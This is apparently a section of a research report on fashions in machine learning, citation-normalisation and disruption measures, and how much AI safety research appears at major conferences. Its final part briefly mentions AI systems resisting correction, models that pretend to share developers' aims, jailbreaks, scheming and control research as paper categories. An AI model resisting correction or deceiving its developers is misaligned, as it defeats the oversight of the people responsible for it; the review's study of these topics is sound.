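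The finding is about objectives and doesn't show that GANs as a whole were a fad. Lucic and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, and much of the later progress came from larger and better architectures. *StudioGAN* (2022) reimplemented 30 GANs in a common framework and found real differences between leading designs. For example, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN. *StudioGAN* also found that, five years after the first warning, some practices still made comparisons unfair.

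Researchers seem to have had better reasons for taking up GANs than for many of their later moves between GAN variants. They could see the generated pictures for themselves, which was good evidence that the approach worked, but when they chose a particular variant, they often had only the best scores reported by its inventors.

Diffusion models later became the leading way to generate images. They learn to remove noise from images in small steps, so they can turn pure noise into a picture. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol at OpenAI reported a Fréchet distance (lower is better) of 4.59 for a diffusion model on ImageNet pictures, compared with 6.95 for the best version of BigGAN. Their model needed a classifier to guide it towards the right category, and without one the distance rose to 10.94. It was also much slower than a GAN, which makes an image in a single pass.

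When researchers began to leave GANs for diffusion models, the newer models had already produced better results, though on a measure with known flaws. Diffusion models also avoid the unstable contest between two networks that makes GANs hard to train. Researchers had invested heavily in GANs, but they still switched once a better method appeared.

### The hardware lottery

A method can also succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery" and uses examples from early computer science to argue that it can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

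The decline of perceptrons fits this explanation quite well. Olazaran notes that the early neural network machines stored their weights as continuous physical quantities, and that digital computers had taken over most computing by about 1965. These computers carried out instructions one at a time, which suited symbolic programs much better than networks of many units working at once. The leading symbolic AI laboratories also had the best access to computers.

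By 2012 the situation had reversed. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network for about a week on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games. These chips do many simple calculations in parallel, and training a neural network consists largely of such calculations.

Researchers can all make the same mistake without herding if each compares two methods on the only kind of computer available and keeps the one that performs better. Their results share the same bias, so a thousand independent trials can all favour the wrong method. In a cascade, people would reach the right answer if they shared their private evidence, but here they would need to try a different kind of machine.

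Hardware can also reinforce a fashion that began for other reasons. Chip makers design for popular methods, which then run faster and attract more researchers. Hooker expects specialised chips to make it increasingly expensive to pursue less popular ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes, for example, that manufacturers now optimise their chips for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Text diffusion, which generates text by a method like the one used to generate images, might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

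That is no longer a good example of neglect. Masked diffusion language models, which are of this kind, were one of the emerging topics Xu and colleagues identified at ICLR, so the hardware did not stop researchers from working on them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware. It recommends writing algorithms for chips that don't yet exist, partly because this helps create a market for them.

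Hardware explains less about choices between methods that run on the same machines. GANs and diffusion models both use graphics processors, and diffusion models became dominant even though they need more computation for each image. Hardware also can't explain why researchers proposed so many GAN objectives that performed alike.

### Was the move to deep learning a fad?

After 2012, enormous numbers of researchers moved to deep learning. One way to tell whether this was a fad or justified is to ask whether someone who ignored what others were doing and looked only at the evidence would also have moved.

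Deep learning probably gained recognition in computer vision on merit rather than through fashion. A small team using it won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a large margin, when most computer vision researchers were working on other methods. The organisers kept the answers for the test images secret and scored every entry in the same way, so a method's popularity could not affect its score.

Later success is weaker evidence than the 2012 result, which came before the rush into neural networks. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, but by then many more people were improving neural networks and few were improving the alternatives. Kernel methods would also have improved with the same effort, although probably not as much, because they scale poorly to large datasets.

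Abandoning old methods too slowly can be as much of a mistake as joining a fad. Bao and colleagues found that researchers who had done well before 2012 adapted more slowly to deep learning. They may have had good reasons to trust the methods they knew, but the evidence had changed.

A justified rush into a field can also include fads. The evidence for neural networks in 2012 did not show that any particular GAN objective from five years later would work, even though GANs were also part of deep learning. A researcher who saw deep learning succeeding could easily have trusted each new topic within it too much.

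### Is machine learning becoming more concentrated?

Historical cases are a poor guide to how common herding is, because people remember the dramatic ones. Measurements of the whole literature avoid this problem, although they can't show whether researchers are right to concentrate on a topic.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the diversity of topics in AI preprints in three ways. One was balance, or how evenly papers are spread across topics. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics without considering how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two:

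diversity = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is topic i's share of the papers and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. Suppose there are three topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others. If the papers are evenly divided, the diversity is 0.67. If 80% of the papers are on one topic and 10% on each of the others, it falls to 0.34, while the Weitzman measure stays the same because all three topics still exist.

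The study found that diversity had stagnated in recent years, a milder result than its title suggests. It also found that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than purely academic research. The timing of the stagnation depended on the measure. The Weitzman measure grew early and then levelled off, except in one version of the calculation, where it rose again before dropping in 2020. That was before language models came to dominate much of the field, so diversity could be quite different now.

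Bernard Koch and three colleagues found in 2021 that researchers working on a given task increasingly used the same few datasets, many of them from a small number of elite institutions. Shared datasets make fair comparisons possible, and the ImageNet result would have persuaded far fewer people without one. But they also mean that everyone's evidence comes from the same few tests. A method that does well on these tests for some accidental reason can therefore become popular even if every researcher who adopts it checks it first.

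Conference submissions give some idea of how much work now goes into language models. Nine of the ten emerging ICLR topics in Xu and colleagues' comparison mainly concern language models or models that combine text and images. Together they had 638 papers in 2025 and 2,313 in 2026, counting each paper once for every topic it belongs to. The 2026 figure is at most 12% of that year's submissions. The true share for language models must be considerably higher, because these new, fast-growing topics leave out most established work on the subject.

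### The age of cited papers

One might also expect researchers who follow fashion to ignore older work. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared papers on reward models with papers on evaluation metrics, which also score a system's outputs, but to measure its performance rather than train it. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year from each area and examined about 10,000 of their citations for each year.

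| Papers from 2025 about | Citations to work less than two years old | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 62.2% | 3.6 years |
| Language models as judges | 68.5% | 3.8 years |
| Evaluation metrics | 46.8% | 5.0 years |

The figures for language models as judges are less reliable, because the search found only 43 papers in the most recent year. In papers on reward models, the share of citations to work more than three years old has also fallen sharply every year.

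This difference could arise without any preference for recent work. If a literature grows by a factor of g every year, the share of it that is less than two years old is

1 − 1/g².

Authors who picked references at random would cite recent work 47% of the time if the literature grew by 37% a year, and 62% of the time if it grew by 63% a year. These shares are close to those for evaluation metrics and reward models, and research on reward models has grown very fast. The low average age of references may therefore be just another effect of topic growth.

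The papers' omissions are better evidence of neglect. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one area to the other, although Gehrmann identified them from keywords, so the exact figure is uncertain. Researchers on reward models had also concluded from a test of translation quality that difficult cases needed more sophisticated methods, without trying any of the existing translation metrics.

Gehrmann therefore ran a three-year-old metric on the same test, which involves predicting which of two translations human judges preferred. On translations from English, the metric was right 86% of the time for Chinese and 68% for German, compared with 80% and 61% for GPT-4o, a far larger language model. On translations into English it did much worse than GPT-4o, scoring 59% for both Chinese and German originals, compared with GPT-4o's 77% and 71%. The older work therefore already contained a better solution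 to part of the problem, though it was not a general replacement for the newer models.

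## Citation measures that adjust for topic popularity

Universities and funders that use citations to judge research rarely rely on raw counts, because these depend so much on a paper's field and age. They usually compare each paper with similar ones, a practice known as field normalisation. Depending on how it is done, this can remove most of a hot topic's advantage or almost none of it.

### Dividing by the average

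The commonest method divides a paper's citations, c, by the average for papers from the same field and year, e:

normalised score = c / e.

A paper with 40 citations scores 1.0 if the average is 40. A paper with 30 citations scores 1.5 if the average is 20, so it ranks higher. The mean normalised citation score of a researcher or university is the average of these scores over all their papers, which is 1.25 for these two papers.

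One highly cited paper can dominate an average citation score. Percentile ranks avoid this by recording only a paper's position among papers from the same field and year. A paper in the top 1% gets the same credit whether it has 500 citations or 50,000. Many universities report the share of their papers in the top 10%, although ties can make it impossible to separate out exactly 10% of papers. If 7% of papers have more than 12 citations and another 6% have exactly 12, a cut-off can select 7% or 13%, but not 10%.

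Source normalisation adjusts each citation instead of the total, so it doesn't require field definitions. In its simplest form, a citation from a paper with r references counts as 1/r, so a citation from a paper with 20 references counts as 0.05 and one from a paper with 50 counts as 0.02. Waltman and van Eck (2013), in *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators*, found that a method of this kind performed poorly, but two other forms of source normalisation generally worked better than dividing by a field average.

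Source normalisation corrects for long reference lists but not for topic growth. In the growth identity, papers average r × g citations, where r is the number of references per paper and g is the topic's growth ratio. Counting each citation as 1/r leaves an average of g, so papers on a topic that doubles still score twice as high, on average, as papers on a steady topic.

### The Relative Citation Ratio

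In *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016) at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced a measure intended to give every paper its own reference group. A paper's co-citation network consists of the other papers that appear with it in the reference lists of later papers. Its field citation rate is the average citation rate of the journals that published the papers in this network. The ratio compares the paper's citations per year with those of NIH-funded papers from the same field and year.

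Hutchins and colleagues used the citation rates of journals because an average over a few individual papers would be unreliable. But using journal rates limits how well the ratio can adjust for topic popularity. In machine learning, papers on fast-growing and shrinking topics appear at the same few conferences, so their field citation rates would be similar.

Another difficulty is that a paper's reference group depends on who cites it. Suppose a paper on a quiet topic gets 4 citations a year and has a field citation rate of 2. Its ratio is 2, leaving aside the NIH comparison. Researchers on a busy topic then discover it and add 2 citations a year. If the papers they cite alongside it now make up half the network and come from journals with a rate of 10, the field citation rate rises to 6. The paper now gets 6 citations a year, but its ratio has fallen to 1.

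In *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017) objected to how the ratio counts a paper's citations and constructs the comparison. Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues (2017) replied in *Additional support for RCR* that these concerns were unfounded, though they accepted that the ratio gives little information about very recent papers.

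The evidence from expert ratings is not very encouraging. *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (Waltman and van Eck, 2018) notes that the ratio's inventors reported a good correlation with expert judgments, while a later study called the correlation "only low to medium". Other normalised measures correlated with expert judgments about as well, so the custom-made reference groups had not clearly improved the results.

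### Choosing the reference group

The papers with 40 and 30 citations scored 1.0 and 1.5 against their own groups. If those groups are two equally large topics in one field, the field average is 30. Against that average, the first paper scores 1.33 and the second 1.0, which reverses their order.

Scores still favor hot topics when papers are compared with a broad reference group. Narrowing the group to a single topic removes this advantage, but also removes any real difference between topics. If a topic has more citations because its problem matters more, or because better researchers work on it, its papers arguably deserve their higher scores. Once every topic has an average of 1.0, an ordinary paper scores the same whether its problem is trivial or vital.

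Waltman and van Eck show how hard it is to choose the level of detail at which to correct citation counts for differences between fields. Information science is cited less than the life sciences, and correcting for that seems fair. But within information science, research on citations and other measures of science is cited more than library science. Within research on these measures, work on citation analysis is cited more than work on co-authorship, and empirical papers on citation analysis may be cited more than theoretical ones. Correcting for every such difference would eventually remove all the information from citation counts. Waltman and van Eck conclude that the choice of level is a value judgment.

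Many evaluators use the roughly 250 subject categories of the Web of Science database, which assigns papers to categories by journal. Ruiz-Castillo and Waltman (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators using algorithmically constructed classification systems of science*, argue that many of these categories are too broad and mix areas with different citation habits. They propose defining fields by algorithm instead, and suggest that a few thousand may be the best number. The Leiden Ranking of universities moved from 800 fields to 4,000 because citation rates still varied too much within the 800, as Nees Jan van Eck explained in the mailing-list discussion *CWTS Leiden Ranking 2015*.

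Even 4,000 fields are too few to isolate most hot topics, since Sjögårde and Didegah's 118,000 topics average about 30 per field. But much narrower groups would limit how high a paper can score. If a topic has n papers in a year, none of them can score more than n, because a paper that received all the citations would have n times the average. The founding paper of a topic with five papers that year can't score above 5, even with 10,000 citations.

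The choice of fields matters most for small groups of papers. Waltman and van Eck calculated scores for a large European university with journal categories and again with about 4,000 fields defined by an algorithm. The share of papers in the top 10% changed by more than five percentage points for 19 of the 130 research groups, but for none of the 13 faculties. In *Scores of a specific field-normalized indicator calculated with different approaches of field-categorization*, Haunschild, Daniels and Bornmann (2021) applied one formula under six classification systems. Most of the systems agreed at least moderately, but one based on citations agreed less with the others.

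A British study that Waltman and van Eck describe suggests that a reference group can be too narrow. Citation scores normalised by field correlated with peer reviewers' assessments, but scores normalised by journal hardly did. Comparing a paper only with others in its journal ignores the fact that a good journal accepted it. The correlation doesn't show that field-normalised scores are free of fashion, because the reviewers may have shared the field's enthusiasms. Developers who train a model to judge papers by comparing pairs from the same field and year also have to choose how narrow the reference group should be.

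### The disruption index

The disruption index, which Chu and Evans used to study large fields, depends on what else people cite when they cite a paper. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed it in 2017. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the work it built on. The index is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

where

- nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references
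- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index runs from −1 to 1. If the three counts are 30, 10 and 60, it is 20/100, or 0.2.

If the paper had also cited a famous work that added 9,900 papers to nₖ, the index would fall to 20/10,000, or 0.002, even though the same people cite the paper in the same way. In *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026) mention a case study in which a single highly cited reference could have such an effect. They also warn that authors could raise their scores by not citing important sources.

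Topic popularity still affects the disruption index. Papers on a busy topic often build on the same few famous works, which pulls their scores towards zero, while a paper with obscure references can easily get a high score. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that three citing papers are enough for a score of 0.33, if two of them cite none of the paper's references, the third does, and nobody else cites those references.

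One remedy is to drop nₖ, which would give a score of 0.5 with or without the famous reference. But Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that this version gives even more papers identical scores. They developed an alternative that represents each paper by two vectors, one for the work it builds on and one for the work that follows, and measures the distance between them.

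A large nₖ moves a score closer to zero but can't change its sign, so it can't explain why Chu and Evans found fewer positive scores in large fields. That result must come from the balance between nᵢ and nⱼ, which also depends on how many references a paper has. Each additional reference is another work that later authors can cite together with the paper.

### Do small teams disrupt science?

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019) made the index famous. In it, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that smaller teams produce more disruptive work. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), Huang and Xie found the same pattern in 47 million papers but think that reference lists explain most of it.

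The average disruption score falls steeply as reference lists get longer, turns negative at about 11 references and levels off near zero after about 30. Huang and Xie tested how much of this decline was mechanical by shuffling which papers cited which, while keeping each paper's numbers of references and citations almost unchanged. About 85% of the decline remained, even though the shuffled citations contained no information about disruption.

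Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher than smaller ones. Deleting references also changes which earlier works a paper is compared with, so Huang and Xie treat the test as a check on the index, not as proof that large teams cause disruption.

In the 1980s, single-author papers averaged 24.7 references, more than papers by teams of any size. But single authors also wrote many papers with very short reference lists, and the index is highest for such papers.

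Huang and Xie also propose calculating the index separately for each reference and averaging the results, so that a long reference list no longer counts against a paper. On this measure, the average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

However, the new measure depends heavily on how many citations a paper has. For example, two papers might share a reference that has 100 citations, and 5% of the papers citing each one might also cite that reference. If the first paper has 1,000 citations and the second has 20, the first scores (950 − 50)/(950 + 50 + 50), or 0.86, and the second scores (19 − 1)/(19 + 1 + 99), or 0.15. Larger teams tend to receive more citations, which might explain much of their advantage. Topic growth would raise the score too, if it brings a paper more citations than its references receive.

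### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported a steep decline in disruptiveness since the mid-twentieth century. The study received wide press coverage and has influenced science policy.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues objected in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that many of the high scores came from database entries without references. For these entries nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, so any citation gives them a score of 1. Databases are more likely to lack references for older papers. If 6% of papers from one year and 1% from a later year had no recorded references, and all other papers averaged zero, the average score would fall from 0.06 to 0.01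 without any change in science.

A few such papers can have a large effect on average disruption scores. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) compares review articles with the papers they review. The reviewed papers should be more disruptive, and they did score higher at first, averaging 0.018 compared with −0.001 for the reviews. Removing less than 2.5% of the papers lowered the reviewed papers' average to −0.007, slightly below the reviews' −0.006.

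*Nature* published a version of Holst and colleagues' criticism in August 2026. VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, reports that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. The published title is more cautious than the preprint's and says only that these artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk had already answered the preprint in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and *Nature* printed a new reply alongside the criticism. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they found a large decline even with their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were not research. Editorials, obituaries and children's books have no references to begin with, so the lack of references is not a database error.

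They describe the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. That gap may be small, since Huang and Xie cite a study which found that Nobel-winning papers don't have much higher disruption scores than ordinary ones.

A separate objection is that reference lists have grown. In Huang and Xie's data, single-author papers averaged 17 references in the 1950s and 36 in the 2010s. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue that longer lists create more links between papers and push the disruption index towards zero. They conclude that nobody should use it to compare different periods. Their later study, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), adjusted for such changes and found almost no trend from 1995 to 2015.

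Park, Leahey and Funk, writing with two others, respond to this in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies. They note that the steepest decline came before 1990, and that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have excluded disruptive work. A large majority of the studies in the inventory report a decline.

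Many of those studies use some version of the same index, so they may share its biases. Evidence that isn't based on citations is harder to dismiss. One study of the wording of US patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car designs, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, but these findings are weak evidence about science.

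The average score can fall without a drop in the number of breakthroughs. One study in the inventory found that the share of papers with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Another found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, when the field was growing quickly.

### Comparing the index with expert judgment

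Huang and Xie tested both versions of the index on six lists of papers that experts had recognised as important. Each figure below is the chance that a measure ranks a random paper from the list higher than a random paper from the rest of the literature. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Recognised papers | Standard index | One reference at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 0.79 | 0.94 |
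| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The standard index did worse than guessing on the last two lists. The new measure did very well on all six. But the recognised papers probably have far more citations than most of the other 47 million papers, so a simple citation count might have done nearly as well.

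Recognised papers are also not necessarily disruptive. Leibel and colleagues describe an analysis of 335 papers from *Science*'s annual lists of breakthroughs, which found that only 11% challenged the existing literature. So a disruption measure that ranks nearly all such papers highly may be measuring fame instead.

*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) reports a better result for the standard index. In a survey, researchers saw examples of disruptive and consolidating papers and then named others of each kind. The papers they called disruptive averaged 0.21 on the index, and those they called consolidating averaged −0.011. On the scale used in the table, the index scored 0.83 at separating the two groups. But the respondents chose clear examples of each kind, which should be easier to tell apart than ordinary papers.

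Leibel and colleagues analysed 1,214 papers whose authors, all at Norwegian institutions, had said whether each was groundbreaking. They compared papers by the same author, so that boastful people would not distort the result, and adjusted for discipline, year and number of references. Papers their authors called groundbreaking scored slightly lower on the standard index. A version that counts a paper in nⱼ only if it cites at least five of the references showed no clear relationship. Authors may misjudge their own work, and they may call a paper groundbreaking without meaning that it replaced earlier research. But half of the papers scored between −0.005 and 0, so the index could hardly distinguish between them.

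Comparisons between countries also give strange results. Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed data from a 2026 study that used the index to argue that ageing scientists produce less disruptive work. Iraq had the largest share of papers with positive scores, at 57.5%, followed by Nigeria at 56%. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may have different citation habits, or may cite local work instead of internationally known papers.

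### Importance that nobody has noticed

None of these measures can reflect importance that nobody has yet noticed. Whether its problem is trivial or vital, an uncited paper has a normalised score of zero, and its disruption score is also zero if anyone cites its references, because nᵢ and nⱼ are both zero.

Comparing a paper's citations with the average for its topic doesn't show whether the topic matters. If papers on an overlooked danger and papers on a pointless question both average 2 citations, a paper with 6 citations scores 3.0 in either topic. Waiting for more citations may help, but it can take decades, as with Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks. Until other researchers take an interest, someone has to read the paper and judge whether its problem matters.

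## How mainstream machine learning venues treat AI safety research

There are three separate questions about safety research at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR: how much of it appears, whether the conferences accept it as readily as other work, and whether researchers outside the safety community cite it. Safety papers could become common because more people submit them, even if reviewers are harsh. They could also collect many citations from a growing community that mostly reads its own work.

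### What counts as safety research

Researchers use the term "AI safety" for very different work. Some study robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when its inputs are noisy or deliberately misleading. Others work on fairness, privacy or the alignment of advanced AI systems. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI research, had to write its own definition because no accepted one existed, as its *How we define AI safety* explains.

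In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from before November 2023 and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. They argue that safety research continues a long engineering tradition and need not involve existential risk. Their database search looked for papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of work on robustness.

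*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defines AI safety more narrowly than *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Silva's definition, taken from AI companies' safety frameworks and from research agendas, covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's method classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

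### Safety's share of accepted papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the most complete count for the three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 by title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 as safety research, again in a fairly narrow sense. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. Silva counted accepted papers at ten conferences and found a similar rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two counts aren't fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same list of subjects.

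Broader definitions give higher shares. *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. By this definition, safety was already common in 2022 and has grown much more slowly than under narrower ones. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that the Observatory's estimate was only 2%, but that estimate covers AI research in general, not just the leading conferences, and predates most of the recent growth.

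Much of this growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found ties for five of the nine papers in 2019 and for 150 of the 954 in 2026. The check probably missed some ties, but not nearly enough to explain the fall in the proportion.

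### Acceptance rates

These counts include only accepted papers, so they can't show how many safety papers the conferences rejected. A subject's acceptance rate is

overall acceptance rate × (share of accepted papers / share of submissions).

ICLR accepted 28.5% of the 2026 submissions in Xu and colleagues' audit. If safety papers made up 8.3% of both accepted papers and submissions, their acceptance rate would also be 28.5%. With the same share of accepted papers, the rate would be 23.7% if safety made up 10% of submissions, and 33.8% if it made up 7%. ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so anyone could calculate safety's actual acceptance rate by running the same classifier on them.

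Most of the growth must have come from an increase in safety submissions. For acceptance rates alone to raise safety's share 25-fold, conferences would have had to accept fewer than 4% of safety papers in 2019 and nearly all of them in 2026.

The ICLR audit has some evidence on subjects close to AI safety. Xu and colleagues found that the label for societal and fairness work was one of three with the most extreme disadvantages in acceptance. ICLR used these three labels only in 2024, and Xu and colleagues warn that the results may partly reflect unclear definitions. Authors choose their own labels, so a fairness paper could easily have gone under another heading. The label also doesn't represent work on aligning advanced systems. Papers on reducing false statements by language models were accepted at almost exactly the average rate in 2026.

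### Citations from outside the safety community

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author averaged 48.1 citations. Raw counts like this can't show whether outsiders read safety papers, because they don't separate citations by other safety researchers from citations by everyone else.

Safety papers would probably be well cited even if only other safety papers cited them, because the field is growing quickly. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. If papers cited only the previous year's papers on their own topic, the 2023 safety papers would average 3.6 times as many citations as papers on a topic that wasn't growing, given equally long reference lists. A fair test of recognition by other researchers would count only citations from outside safety and compare them with the outside citations that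 other topics of similar size receive.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations, partly because they consider citations a noisy measure. They used 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and labelled authors by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to 90.7%.

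The divide may be less sharp than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Researchers can also cite people they would never write a paper with.

### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback is the best-known example of alignment work becoming mainstream. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short video clips of a simulated robot. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

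In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to pick two influential papers for each kind of risk, and OpenAI's paper was one of the two for lack of control over AI systems.

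The field can embrace an idea from alignment research, but this one also made language models much more useful, which gave every company that sells them a reason to adopt it. Its success is weaker evidence that the field would embrace work on alignment problems whose solutions wouldn't improve a product, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

AI safety research can win recognition at mainstream machine learning venues. Research on jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training) and interpretability (what happens inside a model) is now popular at the main conferences. In 2024 ICML gave a best paper award to a study of whether debates between language models help less knowledgeable judges reach the truth. In 2025 ICLR gave an outstanding paper award to a study showing that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's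 reply. These awards rule out a blanket prejudice against safety research, but they are weak evidence of how reviewers treat an ordinary safety paper.

### Popular and rare subjects

Each count assigned every safety paper to one main subject.

| Subject | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
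| Adversarial robustness (resisting misleading inputs) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that people can't easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how advanced AI systems would reason and act) | 27 | 37 |
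| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw so that people can study it) | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risks | 3 | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 2 | 1 |

Silva points out that control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks, which are central to public arguments about catastrophic risk, account for only 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%. In the other count they account for 101 papers, or 4.3%. The counts differ partly because Silva's stops in 2025 and leaves out conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of AI systems appear. Small categories are also sensitive to labelling, because a paper on catching a misaligned model while it misbehaves could be classified as control, monitoring or scheming.

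A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that people have abandoned a subject. Silva's safety papers include six on agent foundations from 2020 and eight from 2025. Because the rest of safety research grew roughly 45-fold over that period, the subject's share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and Silva describes it as having almost disappeared.

### Who decides which problems are important?

Counting papers shows roughly how much effort a topic gets. Whether the topic is neglected also depends on how important it is, which people disagree about. AI companies and the researchers who wrote the leading safety agendas consider the rare topics in the table important.

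Silva thinks this judgment is too narrow. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in their titles or abstracts, and none names Black communities. This is partly because Silva's rules classify most work on social bias as ethics. However, Silva also looked at how papers in every category describe racial harm, and only three of 254 papers on race used the language of safety. Some of the others were about safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English.

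*Brainrot* argues that using AI may cause people to lose skills or become addicted, and finds only ten papers on such threats among about 18,000 from leading conferences in 2025.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* decided against rating each paper's relevance to existential risk because language models judged this badly and people sometimes disagreed with each other. A recognition reward that scored importance directly would face the same problem, because there is no agreed measure of importance to check the scores against.

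### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Even a popular safety subject may not do much for safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. (A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models.) They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined these into a capability score,

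capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ Bᵢⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on test j. The weights wⱼ come from principal component analysis, a method that here finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. Finally, they compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical. They reversed some scores so that a higher one always means safer.

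| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Agreement with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
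| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined tracked capability closely. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. They add that people often treat a paper as safety research because a well-known safety team wrote it, or because its authors described it that way to win a grant.

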